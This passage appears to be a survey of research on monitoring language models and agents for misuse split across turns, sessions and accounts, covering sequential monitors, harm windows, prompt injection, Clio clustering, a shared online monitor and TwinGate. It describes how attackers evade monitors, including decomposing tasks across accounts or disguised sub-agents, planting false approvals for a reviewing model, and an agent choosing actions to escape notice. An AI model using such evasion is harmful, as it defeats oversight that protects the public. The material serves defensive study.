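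Chen and colleagues tried ten models as monitors and found that a small model could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if its prompt included worked examples or asked it to reason step by step. Pramod and colleagues got less encouraging results with the same prompts on two newer open-weight models. When the prompt included worked examples, Google's Gemma 4 gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of benign runs, so no threshold could keep false positives under their 10% limit. Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor write 49 to 80 times as much text but raised its AUC by at most 0.036, and on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 it slightly lowered the AUC. The plainest prompt did well on both models, with AUCs of 0.945 and 0.966, so the results support using a cheap monitor more than they support using elaborate prompts.

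Pramod and colleagues also built their own sequential monitor, which reads the agent's replies and tool results as well as the requests. On split tasks, it had a higher AUC than a monitor that reads only the agent's latest message, by 0.033 to 0.089 across all nine models that ran both. It needed little computing power, since a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters reached 0.941 and one with 27 billion reached 0.963.

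An attacker might mix unrelated requests into the split task. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that this makes the harmful goal harder to recognize. Pramod and colleagues tested this on their own monitors by adding a benign request, with a 50% chance, in each gap between harmful ones, which lengthened the average run from 30 messages to 42. With Gemma 4, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points and AUC changed by at most 0.012.

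Even the monitor that reads one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90, far above Llama Guard 3's 0.60 on the biology fragments in BSD. One reason is that a single high score anywhere in a run is enough to flag it, so the monitor has many chances to catch a harmful run. Another is that the harm was often visible in the agents' actions. A language model that labeled the transcripts found a concretely harmful action in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful runs. Split tasks that consist only of questions and answers would probably be harder to catch.

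### Finding the answer that completes the harm

The danger of a question depends partly on how the model will answer it. If the detective-novel chatbot answers the question about Latin with "several of the guests had a classical education", the murderer stays hidden, but a list of names would give the murderer away. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot distinguish these cases.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose a response-aware monitor, which reads each answer after the model has written it but before the user gets it. The monitor looks for the first turn at which the conversation, including the new answer, would give a capable person enough to achieve a harmful goal g:

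t* = the smallest t for which (earlier turns + question t + candidate answer t) is sufficient for g

If the monitor blocks before t*, it withholds answers that were not yet dangerous. After t*, the user already has what they need.

To train such a monitor, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 conversations, 20 for each of 400 harmful and 400 benign goals. An automated attacker pursued the harmful goals, which were in chemistry and cybersecurity, by asking series of harmless-looking questions and changing direction when the model refused. An evaluator marked t*, the turn at which the answers became sufficient for the goal. The matching benign goals used the same technical vocabulary.

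Their monitor, TurnGate, is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Training rewarded it for letting earlier answers through and for blocking exactly at t*, and penalized it for missing t*, blocking a benign conversation, or blocking a harmful one too soon. The table compares it with other monitors on conversations about goals it had not seen in training. All figures are percentages, and a conversation counts as missed if the monitor blocked it too late or never.

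| Monitor | Benign conversations passed | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 as a sequential monitor, reading questions only | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Small Qwen model trained without the t* marks | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
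| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

TurnGate had the best balance, but it still blocked one in six benign conversations. The benign conversations were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

The table only partly supports Shen and colleagues' claim that reading the answers is essential. Access to the answers did not help much without training. GPT-5.2 missed far more harmful conversations when it read the answers than when it read only the questions, though it also passed more benign ones. The marks for t* seem to have mattered more, since the same small model trained without them blocked nearly two-thirds of harmful conversations too early and blocked almost 40% of benign ones.

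TurnGate also weakened against a persistent attacker. When an automated attacker could change its approach after each block, it succeeded on 26% of goals in the first round of five attempts and on just under 68% by the fifth round. Detection also depended on the subject of the training data. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% for one trained on cybersecurity.

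Some monitors, such as the evaluator in *THRD* (2026), examine each answer after the user has received it and use the result at the next turn. This design is based on the idea that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a violation, though it may show where the conversation is heading. The delay is acceptable while the harm is still building up, but the warning comes too late if the user has already received the answer that completes it.

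Blocking is also a crude response when the monitor is unsure. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor that can give the model private instructions before it answers. It can tell the model to ask what the user is trying to do, leave out certain details, steer toward a safer goal, or refuse. Training rewarded TrajSafe most for leaving benign conversations alone and stepping in once or twice in malicious ones.

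Guo and colleagues first gave three models 132 harmful goals, each stated either in one request or over several turns. Moving from one request to several turns raised GPT-5-mini's harm score from 0% to 14.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 9.9% to 86.4%. Guo and colleagues report that TrajSafe reduced harm substantially while rarely refusing benign requests. Asking about intent is a small inconvenience to honest users, but dishonest users can lie, as the attackers in the Talos logs did.

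### Early, timely and late flags

An agent causes harm through its actions, some of which can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. They give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

Suppose a publisher's staff use an agent that can search the company's files and post on a fan forum. The last chapter of an unreleased detective novel is sealed until publication day. One employee wants to leak the ending and divides the job into small requests:

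| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks for a list of the characters | Early |
| 4 | The agent drafts a forum post with a blank for the murderer's name | Early |
| 7 | The employee asks the agent to check the last chapter | Early |
| 8 | The agent announces that it will open the sealed chapter | Timely (the window opens) |
| 9 | The agent opens the chapter | Timely |
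| 13 | The agent announces that it will post the murderer's name | Timely |
| 14 | The agent posts the name | Timely (the window closes) |
| 15 | The forum confirms the post | Late |

The window runs from message 8 to message 14. Drafting the post at message 4 doesn't start the window because an unpublished draft does no harm. A flag at message 14 still counts because the monitor can block the post before it appears.

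A harm window is a less strict target than the single turn t* that Shen and colleagues look for. In the split tasks that Pramod and colleagues studied, the median window was ten messages long, and the longest was 60.

### Seventeen monitors on two kinds of attack

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Besides the split tasks from DecomposedHarm, it includes 2,828 transcripts of prompt injection, in which an email, web page or other outside source contains an instruction that the agent may follow as if it came from the user. For example, an attacker might send the publisher a fan letter with an instruction to post the ending, and the publisher's agent might read it while summarizing fan mail for an innocent user.

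They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results for four of them, all using Gemma 4, with at most 10% of benign runs flagged. In the last row, one call to the model picks out quotations that bear on the agent's conduct, and a second call judges that conduct from only those quotations and the original task.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: recall (%) | Split tasks: first flag in window (%) | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in window (%) |
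|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; its action | 0.90 | 78 | 33 | 0.92 | 62 |
| Whole conversation; intent of the requests | 0.96 | 96 | 17 | 0.52 | – |
| Whole conversation; latest action | 0.95 | 94 | 43 | 0.99 | 95 |
| Selected quotations; the agent's conduct | 0.95 | 93 | 50 | 0.99 | 90 |

The content-framed monitor in the second row was the best at recognizing split tasks, by a small margin, but hardly better than guessing on prompt injection. It had no usable threshold for prompt injection because any threshold that flagged anything also flagged at least 63% of benign runs. This happened because the malicious letter is in the transcript whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor that rates the words finds the same alarming instruction in both cases. A monitor that rates the action can tell whether the agent posted an ending or just summarized the mail.

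Pramod and colleagues checked this explanation by changing one of Chen and colleagues' prompts to include the agent's messages and ask about its latest action. On prompt injection, the new prompt raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check each tool action before the agent carries it out. They generated pairs of agent runs with the same context, one with a safe action and the other with an unsafe one. On two agent benchmarks, the guard model reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3% compared with no guard, while the agents' average score for useful work fell by 2.8 points.

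Guard models did much better on the split tasks in Pramod and colleagues' test than in Shen and colleagues' test, where Llama Guard 3 missed almost everything. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, had an AUC of 0.91 and caught 83% of harmful runs. The tasks were different, and agents' actions are probably easier to recognize as harmful than answers about chemistry. Shen and colleagues also used the model's safe or unsafe label, while Pramod and colleagues used its estimated probability of harm and chose a threshold. A guard that labels everything safe may still assign somewhat higher probabilities to the harmful cases.

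### Why most mistimed flags were early

On split tasks, the monitors recognized most harmful runs, but at most half of their first flags fell inside the window. Nearly all of the mistimed flags were early, since late flags occurred in 3% of harmful runs or fewer. The percentages in the table are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same benign runs they used for testing. With a threshold fixed in advance on separate runs, only 21% of first flags from the action-framed monitor in the third row fell inside the window, compared with 38% from the monitor that used quotations.

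Some flags counted as early because of how Pramod and colleagues scored the monitors. The content-framed monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it, as with a flag at message 7 in the publisher's case. That flag would stop the leak, but the scoring gives it no credit. When Pramod and colleagues used only the scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%.

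They also examined 21 early flags by hand. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had marked the harm too late, and one was unjustified.

It's debatable whether flagging preparation is a mistake. Stopping the publisher's agent at message 4 prevents the leak as surely as stopping it at message 8, and the 10% limit on false positives gives honest users some protection. But the test may include few benign runs in which someone makes the same preparations for a good reason. Another employee could draft the same forum post for publication day, and a monitor that stops the draft would stop that employee too.

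Runs in which the agent refuses raise a similar problem. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful runs up to the point where the window opens, then had the agent decline to continue. The content-framed monitor flagged 95% of these runs and scored the refusals themselves 9.3 out of 10 on average. When an agent says it won't open the sealed chapter because someone seems to be planning a leak, a monitor that checks for malicious intent counts the statement as confirmation. The action-framed monitor gave the refusals the lowest possible score, but it still flagged 47% of the runs because of preparation earlier in the run.

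Pramod and colleagues count all of these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. That makes sense for a monitor that decides whether to interrupt an agent, but a flag on someone whose request the agent refused could be useful if the monitor's purpose is to help staff find malicious users.

The transcripts and labels also have limits. One Gemma model wrote every agent message in the split-task runs and made up the tool results, and Claude Opus 5 labeled the message where each split-task window opened. A model from another company also labeled 40 runs, and its labels matched exactly in 27, so some of the apparent mistiming may reflect disagreement about when harm begins.

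The benchmark also can't show how monitors would fare against an attacker who adapts. In a small test, Pramod and colleagues had a model reword stored transcripts without changing the actions, and the action-framed monitor missed at most 1 of 40 runs for each type of attack. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the adversary and chooses its actions to escape notice. There, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten tries, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

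### Summaries of long agent runs

Rereading everything becomes impractical when a model operates a computer, because screenshots and page text can bring a single interaction to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When Anthropic launched its computer-use feature in October 2024, it added a monitor that works from summaries, a method Sumers and colleagues call hierarchical summarization.

In the first stage, a language model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user seemed to want, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so in the second stage a model reads them together, describes the overall pattern of use, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions. The second stage usually covers a single user's interactions, so it can span more than one session.

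The second stage helps identify click farms, for example. One summary that reads "opened a shop's page and clicked an advertisement" is weak evidence, but a few hundred about the same advertisement are hard to explain as routine testing. The monitor can also report harms that its instructions don't specifically cover, as Anthropic's monitor did when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

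This monitor directs Anthropic's staff to accounts that may need a warning or a ban. It doesn't stop an agent mid-task, and Anthropic uses it alongside classifiers that can act sooner. The staff read the overall summary first. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, which protects users against a mistaken summary. They may never review harmful use that the summary omits.

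Anthropic staff checked the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a user with 300 interactions would have about six summaries that left out something important. Sumers and colleagues found the overall summaries reliable in practice but say their quality is harder to measure because they contain broader inferences.

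Such a check could miss a weakness in how summaries handle split tasks. The summarizer must choose what to keep from one interaction before anyone knows what the others contain. A conversation about the novel's dinner scene might be summarized as "the user asked about minor characters", which is accurate and seems complete. But it omits which characters stayed after dinner, the one fact that matters when a later conversation is about who reads Latin. Someone comparing the summary with the first conversation alone would have little reason to object.

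A summary can also lead a monitor to the wrong verdict. Pramod and colleagues had one model call summarize the untrusted content for a second call, which gave the verdict. On the split-task data, this monitor gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of benign runs, and they traced most of these errors to the summary priming the second call. Shen and colleagues gave guard models a summary of each conversation instead of the full text, and the models missed most of the harmful conversations. Llama Guard 3 still missed 99% of them, and Qwen's guard model missed 82%, slightly more than it had with the full text.

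The monitor that selects quotations avoids some of this, because the second call reads the original words. With Gemma 4, it had the most timely flags on split tasks. With Qwen3.6, its AUC on those tasks was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the action-framed monitor that read everything. Selecting quotations still means deciding which passages matter, but this monitor selects again after every agent message, so it can quote an earlier passage that has since become important.

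## Monitors that join requests across sessions and accounts

A monitor that stores only one session loses its record when the session ends. If the reader of the detective novel asks about the dinner on Monday, left-handed guests on Tuesday and Latin on Wednesday, in a new chat each time, the monitor checks each question separately. To connect them, the service has to keep a record of what each account has asked. If the reader also uses a different account each day, the service has to compare records across accounts.

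### Memory for one account

The simplest memory is a rolling window, which holds an account's most recent prompts from any session. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried one in their BSD study. It held fewer than 100 prompts because the classifier could process only a limited amount of text, and it worked well when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. But a window eventually drops every prompt, however suspicious, so a question that a reader asked about the dinner 200 prompts ago no longer counts against them.

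Their alternative is a buffer that keeps an account's 30 most suspicious prompts, whatever their age. Their trained version of Llama Guard 3 scores each prompt as it arrives, and a prompt that scores high enough replaces the least suspicious one in the buffer. A language model then reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and labels the account harmful or benign. The service denies later requests from accounts labeled harmful. The design adds little overhead because it stores only a few prompts per account and makes one extra model call.

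To test it, the researchers simulated users by drawing 10 to 400 prompts at random from their collection. The table compares the buffer with judging prompts one at a time.

| Model that gives the verdict | AUC, single prompts | AUC, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The small guard model gained little from the extra evidence. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at finding a pattern in 30 of them, which the researchers attribute to its greater ability to use information in its input. Benign traffic dilutes the window and the buffer, and enough of it sharply raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tested.

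The buffer also assumes that each account belongs to one person. If someone stole a company's API key, the buffer would probably collect the thief's prompts even if they made up only 1% of the traffic, so it would work better than measuring the account's violation rate. But the service would then block the company that owns the key.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) also reports good results from a small buffer, this one holding 50 fragments drawn from many sessions. The study compared it with a monitor that judged each session separately and one that read the complete log of all sessions. On scenarios where no single session revealed the attack, both of these monitors lost roughly half the recall they had achieved on another set, while the buffer kept its recall. The complete log fit easily within the model's input limit, so the model had all the evidence but failed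 to pick it out.

This test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set. It used only Claude models as monitors, and Azarafrooz had not tuned the prompts. A model can reuse its earlier computation for the opening part of an input if that part hasn't changed, so rereading a buffer takes more computation if its entries keep changing order. Azarafrooz's overall score therefore gives detection 70% of the weight and the stability of the buffer's order 30%.

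### Clio and the spam accounts

In late 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations from many accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic built it mainly to study how people use Claude, but its safety staff use it too. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights, according to a later note on the company's announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio works on a batch of past conversations. A model first describes each one briefly, for example as "the user asked for a positive review of a restaurant". Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard k-means algorithm then groups similar embeddings into clusters. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff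 can browse.

Suppose the marketing firm spreads its 5,000 review requests over 500 accounts, with ten requests each. No account would look busy, but Clio would probably put most of the requests in one cluster. That cluster would also include honest diners' requests, so someone would still have to work out which accounts belonged to the firm.

Clio groups conversations fairly accurately and cheaply. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

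Clio protects privacy in four steps. First, the model that describes each conversation leaves out private details. Second, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. Third, the model that summarizes each cluster also leaves out private details. Fourth, another model checks the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private details. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

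Anthropic turns off the second and fourth steps when it uses Clio to look for misuse, because they could hide the accounts it wants to find. Those results can lead staff back to individual accounts, so only a small number of authorized people may see them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that a local copy of Clio with all four steps on leaked the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial chats targeted. But outside auditors whom Anthropic later hired could not identify any users. The audit was part of a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies with Clio.

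The clearest example of aggregate harm that Clio exposed was a network of automated spam accounts. Many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Clio grouped their conversations into one large cluster. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, which is against the rules, and removed them.

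Clio also found many accounts that used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation, but removed these because they were coordinated. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these groups varied their text enough to get past tools that search for matching strings, but Clio still linked them because it compares meaning.

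Clusters can also reveal errors in per-message classifiers. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how concerning a Claude model judged them to be. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted résumé help and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

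Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it can't find a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because a cluster may include innocent people. Clio also works only on past conversations, so the spammers had their keywords before anyone noticed the pattern.

### One attack divided among separate agents

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues wanted to make this kind of comparison while requests were still arriving. To test it, they used capture-the-flag exercises to build an attack that a monitor could recognize only across accounts. In these exercises, a player breaks into a practice system or takes apart a program to find hidden text.

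In one experiment, a supervising model had the whole task and gave narrow parts of it to other agents, describing them as ordinary engineering work. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the agents ran on the more capable GPT-5.2. Each agent started with an empty context, as if it ran under its own account, and the supervisor combined the results. On ten hard exercises, gpt-oss-120b alone solved none. With ten agents, it solved 36.7% when it disguised the parts and 40.0% when it didn't, so hiding the purpose made little difference.

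As with the BSD questions, a stronger supervisor gained less. GLM-5 solved 90% of the exercises both alone and when it gave disguised parts to GPT-5.2.

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 mini as a standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time. At modest false-positive rates, it caught essentially all attacks that divided the task within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of the distributed ones. Distributed attacks could take more than twice as many actions before detection and complete nearly all of the exploit, whereas single-conversation attacks were typically still gaining access when the monitor caught them.

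### The online monitor, step by step

The new design keeps the standard monitor and adds a memory that all accounts share. It handles each request as follows:

1. The standard monitor scores the request and its context from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. An embedding model turns the context into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
3. The monitor compares this list with the center of each existing cluster. If the nearest center is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its center slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
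4. The cluster stores the request with its score. It removes duplicates and keeps its entries in order of suspicion.
5. If the request's own score is high, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious entries from other sessions, the monitor sends the evidence to a second language model. A cluster qualifies when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of them are individually high.
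6. The second model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to allow the request. Requests that don't reach this step go through.

To apply the steps to the detective novel with invented scores, suppose a cluster goes to the second model when its three highest scores total more than 0.8.

| Account | Question | Score | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who stayed after dinner? | 0.25 | Starts a cluster and allows the question |
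| B | When was the novel published? | 0.01 | Puts it in another cluster and allows it |
| C | Which characters are left-handed? | 0.30 | Adds it to A's cluster, now at 0.55, and allows it |
| D | Which characters read Latin? | 0.35 | Adds it to the same cluster, now at 0.90, and asks the second model |

None of the scores would lead a per-message classifier to flag a message. But the second model gets all three questions at once and can infer that the answers would identify the murderer.

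The monitor can't tell whether A, C and D are one person or three members of a book club. The researchers instruct it to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. This makes sense for hacking, since few honest people would independently attempt parts of the same break-in. It would be a mistake for the novel, because a popular book has many readers with similar questions.

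### What each request costs

The monitor must be fast because the user is waiting. If d is the length of each embedding and N is the number of stored transcripts, regrouping everything for each request takes on the order of dN² operations. Comparing the new request with every old one takes dN. The online monitor compares it only with the centers of M clusters:

cost per request = standard monitor + (dM + M log M) + q × C

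The M log M term comes from sorting the clusters by similarity. C is the cost of the second language model, and q is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 otherwise.

With a million transcripts, 5,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, regrouping would take about 10¹⁵ operations, and comparing with every transcript would take about a billion. Comparing with the cluster centers takes about 5 million, and the sorting adds about 60,000. The second model needs much more computation than this, so the design is practical only if q is nearly always 0. In the experiments, about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay, and the slowest 1% or so had to wait for the second model.

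### How much the shared memory helped

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed conversations from 50 distributed attacks into benign ones, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini. The false-positive rate here is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
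|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Online stateful | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | about 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Online stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Online stateful | 85.0 | 4.30 |

The shared memory improved detection at both levels of traffic. In the last two rows, it halved the number of false alarms needed to catch the same share of campaigns. It also caught attacks sooner. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, its 99th-percentile time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns.

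The standard monitor caught 55% in this test, compared with a fifth in the earlier experiment. The two tests used different sets of tasks and different benign traffic, so the gap is weak evidence about the monitor. A campaign counts as caught if even one request is denied, so other parts of the attack may already have succeeded.

The researchers report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The table shows the fall in the monitor's own recall more clearly than the narrowing, because the rows for 10 and 100 have different false-positive rates. Even with 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the share of attacks is still very high. In one example, 272 harmful conversations are hidden among 27,200 benign ones. If 1.47% of the benign conversations included a refusal, that would be about 400, so innocent users would outnumber attackers among those refused. The imbalance would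 be worse on a real service, where attacks are probably a much smaller share of traffic.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They knew how it worked, could look up the score and cluster of each request, and could open as many sessions as they liked. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names.

They found two main weaknesses. First, related requests sometimes ended up in several neighboring clusters, none of which had enough evidence for a review, so the researchers matched each request to a set of nearby clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and kept causing false alarms about honest users. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

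The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. People developing a jailbreak try many similar versions of it, often under new accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off, so the gain came from comparing sessions and not just from reading more text.

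Some testers tried to mislead the second model by planting false approvals in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that their design helps but doesn't solve the problem, because attackers who work very hard to disguise their requests can still complete part of a task.

### Practice targets and simulated users

Nobody outside an AI company has real traffic with labeled attacks, so the researchers used substitutes for both the traffic and the attacks. The harmful tasks were legal security exercises widely used in teaching. For the test, the monitor had to treat them as forbidden and allow ordinary programming and defensive security work. The researchers say this isn't a recommendation to refuse such exercises, and they warn the second model in its instructions that the policy may block legitimate defenders.

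The benign traffic came from public collections of coding-agent and web conversations. Most programmers in these collections are fixing bugs or adding features, so their requests may differ from a security exercise in topic as well as purpose, and the monitor could have separated the two partly by topic. A real service has thousands of security professionals whose work would fall into the same clusters as an attacker's, and the 1.47% figure might be much higher for them.

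The attacks were also unusually uniform. One program divided up all of the tasks, which may have given the pieces a common style that the embedding model could use to group them. Pieces written by separate human attackers might not share a style.

### Accounts that are alike but not suspicious

Adding up suspicion scores won't help if every score is close to zero, as may happen when a rival company collects ordinary answers for distillation. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested monitors that instead look for groups of accounts with unusually similar questions. Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user's, into traffic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

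Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. When campaigns drew their prompts from standard training datasets, a monitor that compared accounts caught them in 86% to 100% of the weeks tested, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In an earlier round of tests, nearly all the accounts it flagged were part of the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Investigators could start from the flagged accounts but would still have to find the rest.

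The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that could catch them and keep false alarms low. Ordinary users also act alike, for example when a class gets the same homework or a company runs one script from several accounts. To be detected, a campaign has to stand out from the most distinctive of these groups. Simulated customers who ran a public math test from a few accounts set off the monitor about as often as distillers did.

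### TwinGate and matching by intent

The buffer needs a stable account, and the online monitor needs at least a record of which requests belong to the same session. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has neither. Requests from all users arrive in a single anonymous stream, and the monitor receives only their text. Any number of other users' requests can come between two pieces of a split task.

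Ordinary embeddings don't work well here because pieces of one task can be about very different things, such as left-handed characters and Latin. TwinGate therefore uses two small models called encoders, each of which turns a request into a list of numbers. One is an ordinary encoder that represents the request's literal meaning. The other learns to place requests close together if they serve the same harmful goal.

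The second encoder learns this from examples of harmful goals and their pieces. Training pulls the pieces of a goal together and pushes them away from everything else. It never pulls benign requests together, because that would squeeze very different requests into a few tight groups near the harmful ones. When the researchers trained a version that did, its performance collapsed.

The training data also includes the complete harmful goal as an anchor. The encoder may have trouble connecting left-handedness with Latin, but it can connect each of them with "who is the murderer?" If both pieces lie within r of that question, they can be at most 2r apart. Leaving out the complete goals made the results much worse.

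When a new request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether it means nearly the same as an earlier one. If so, the new request gets the earlier verdict. If not, the monitor finds the stored request that is closest to it in intent:

block if the highest intent similarity > threshold; otherwise allow

TwinGate needs only one close match to an earlier request to block a new one. If someone asks about left-handed characters, nothing matches and the question is answered, but TwinGate could match a later question about Latin, from any account, to the first and block it. On a test subset, this rule caught 77% of harmful goals, and the first block came on average at request 2.65, after one or two answers had gone out. Requiring three matches lowered the share of goals caught to 51% and delayed the average first block to request 4.11.

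### TwinGate's results

Sun, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million instructions, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and about 250,000 benign ones. The same three models split both the harmful and benign goals, so the encoder couldn't recognize harmful pieces just by a model's writing style. They used about 80% of the data for training and the rest for tuning and testing, with all the pieces of a goal in the same part.

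TwinGate had a recall above 0.76 and a false-positive rate below 0.2% on goals it hadn't seen in training. A goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one piece of it. Llama Guard 3 had much lower recall at a similar false-positive rate. A sequential monitor with a fixed window had fairly good recall but flagged more than 10% of benign requests. That kind of monitor does much better when its window holds one user's session instead of a mix of requests from different users.

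TwinGate is also fast, because its encoders are small and can run while the main model is processing the prompt. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for the larger filters. At that speed, though, it would wrongly block about three requests every second with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

TwinGate's false-alarm rate on a real service could differ from the measured one because the researchers removed repeated requests from the test data. On a real service, many people ask the same thing, and TwinGate repeats its earlier verdict each time. If it wrongly blocks a student's question about Latin, it will also block the next student who asks in nearly the same words, whereas correctly allowing the first question prevents false alarms on the repeats.

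Memory is another limit. One processor with 40 gigabytes can hold about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. To save space, TwinGate can merge similar old requests into one entry. With merging, it performed nearly as well with room for a quarter of the traffic, even when the pieces of each task arrived as far apart as possible, but noticeably worse with room for 15%. Storing a quarter of one day's traffic at that rate would take about four such processors for each of the two encoders, and covering the several months over which Hephaestus ran would take hundreds of processors.

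The researchers also had an automated attacker try to achieve harmful goals through TwinGate. The attacker succeeded 99% of the time with no defense and 9% of the time with TwinGate. Its failed attempts helped the monitor, because each one left another stored request for later ones to match. An attacker with a complete copy of TwinGate succeeded only 18% of the time.

These results are encouraging for a monitor that knows nothing about accounts. But the benign requests in the test came mostly from general instruction datasets, and few of the people who wrote them would have wanted the same pieces of information as an attacker. In a later test that included honest users who did want those pieces, Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that adapted versions of TwinGate and the online clustering monitor either let attacks through or blocked too many honest requests.

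## What a monitor cannot know when accounts cannot be linked

TwinGate and the online monitor both look for requests that seem to serve one harmful purpose. Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied what such monitors can achieve when honest users make the same requests and nothing visible links the attacker's accounts. They proved limits that apply to every monitor under those conditions, then tested ten policies on traffic designed to match those conditions.

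### Who sends the requests and who combines the answers

A linkable group, in their terms, is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, timing, routing or other data. An access coalition is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. The two often differ. A writing app that serves a thousand customers through a single account is one linkable group but a thousand coalitions. The French-speaking activist who alternated between stolen keys was one coalition using many accounts, which also carried their owners' requests.

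When a task is split across accounts, the harm comes from combining the answers, but the service can examine accounts together only if it can link them. Suppose one account asks the detective-novel chatbot who stayed after dinner, another asks who is left-handed, and a third asks who reads Latin. The accounts could belong to three strangers, who each learn little from one answer, or to one reader, who uses all three answers to work out the murderer. The service receives the same words from the same accounts in the same order either way, because the reader combines the answers on their own computer.

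The monitor receives the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions. (If it uses random numbers, we can assume it draws the same ones in both.) Allowing all three questions is correct if they come from strangers but a mistake if they come from a single reader, and the reverse is true of blocking one. The monitor never receives information that would distinguish the two cases.

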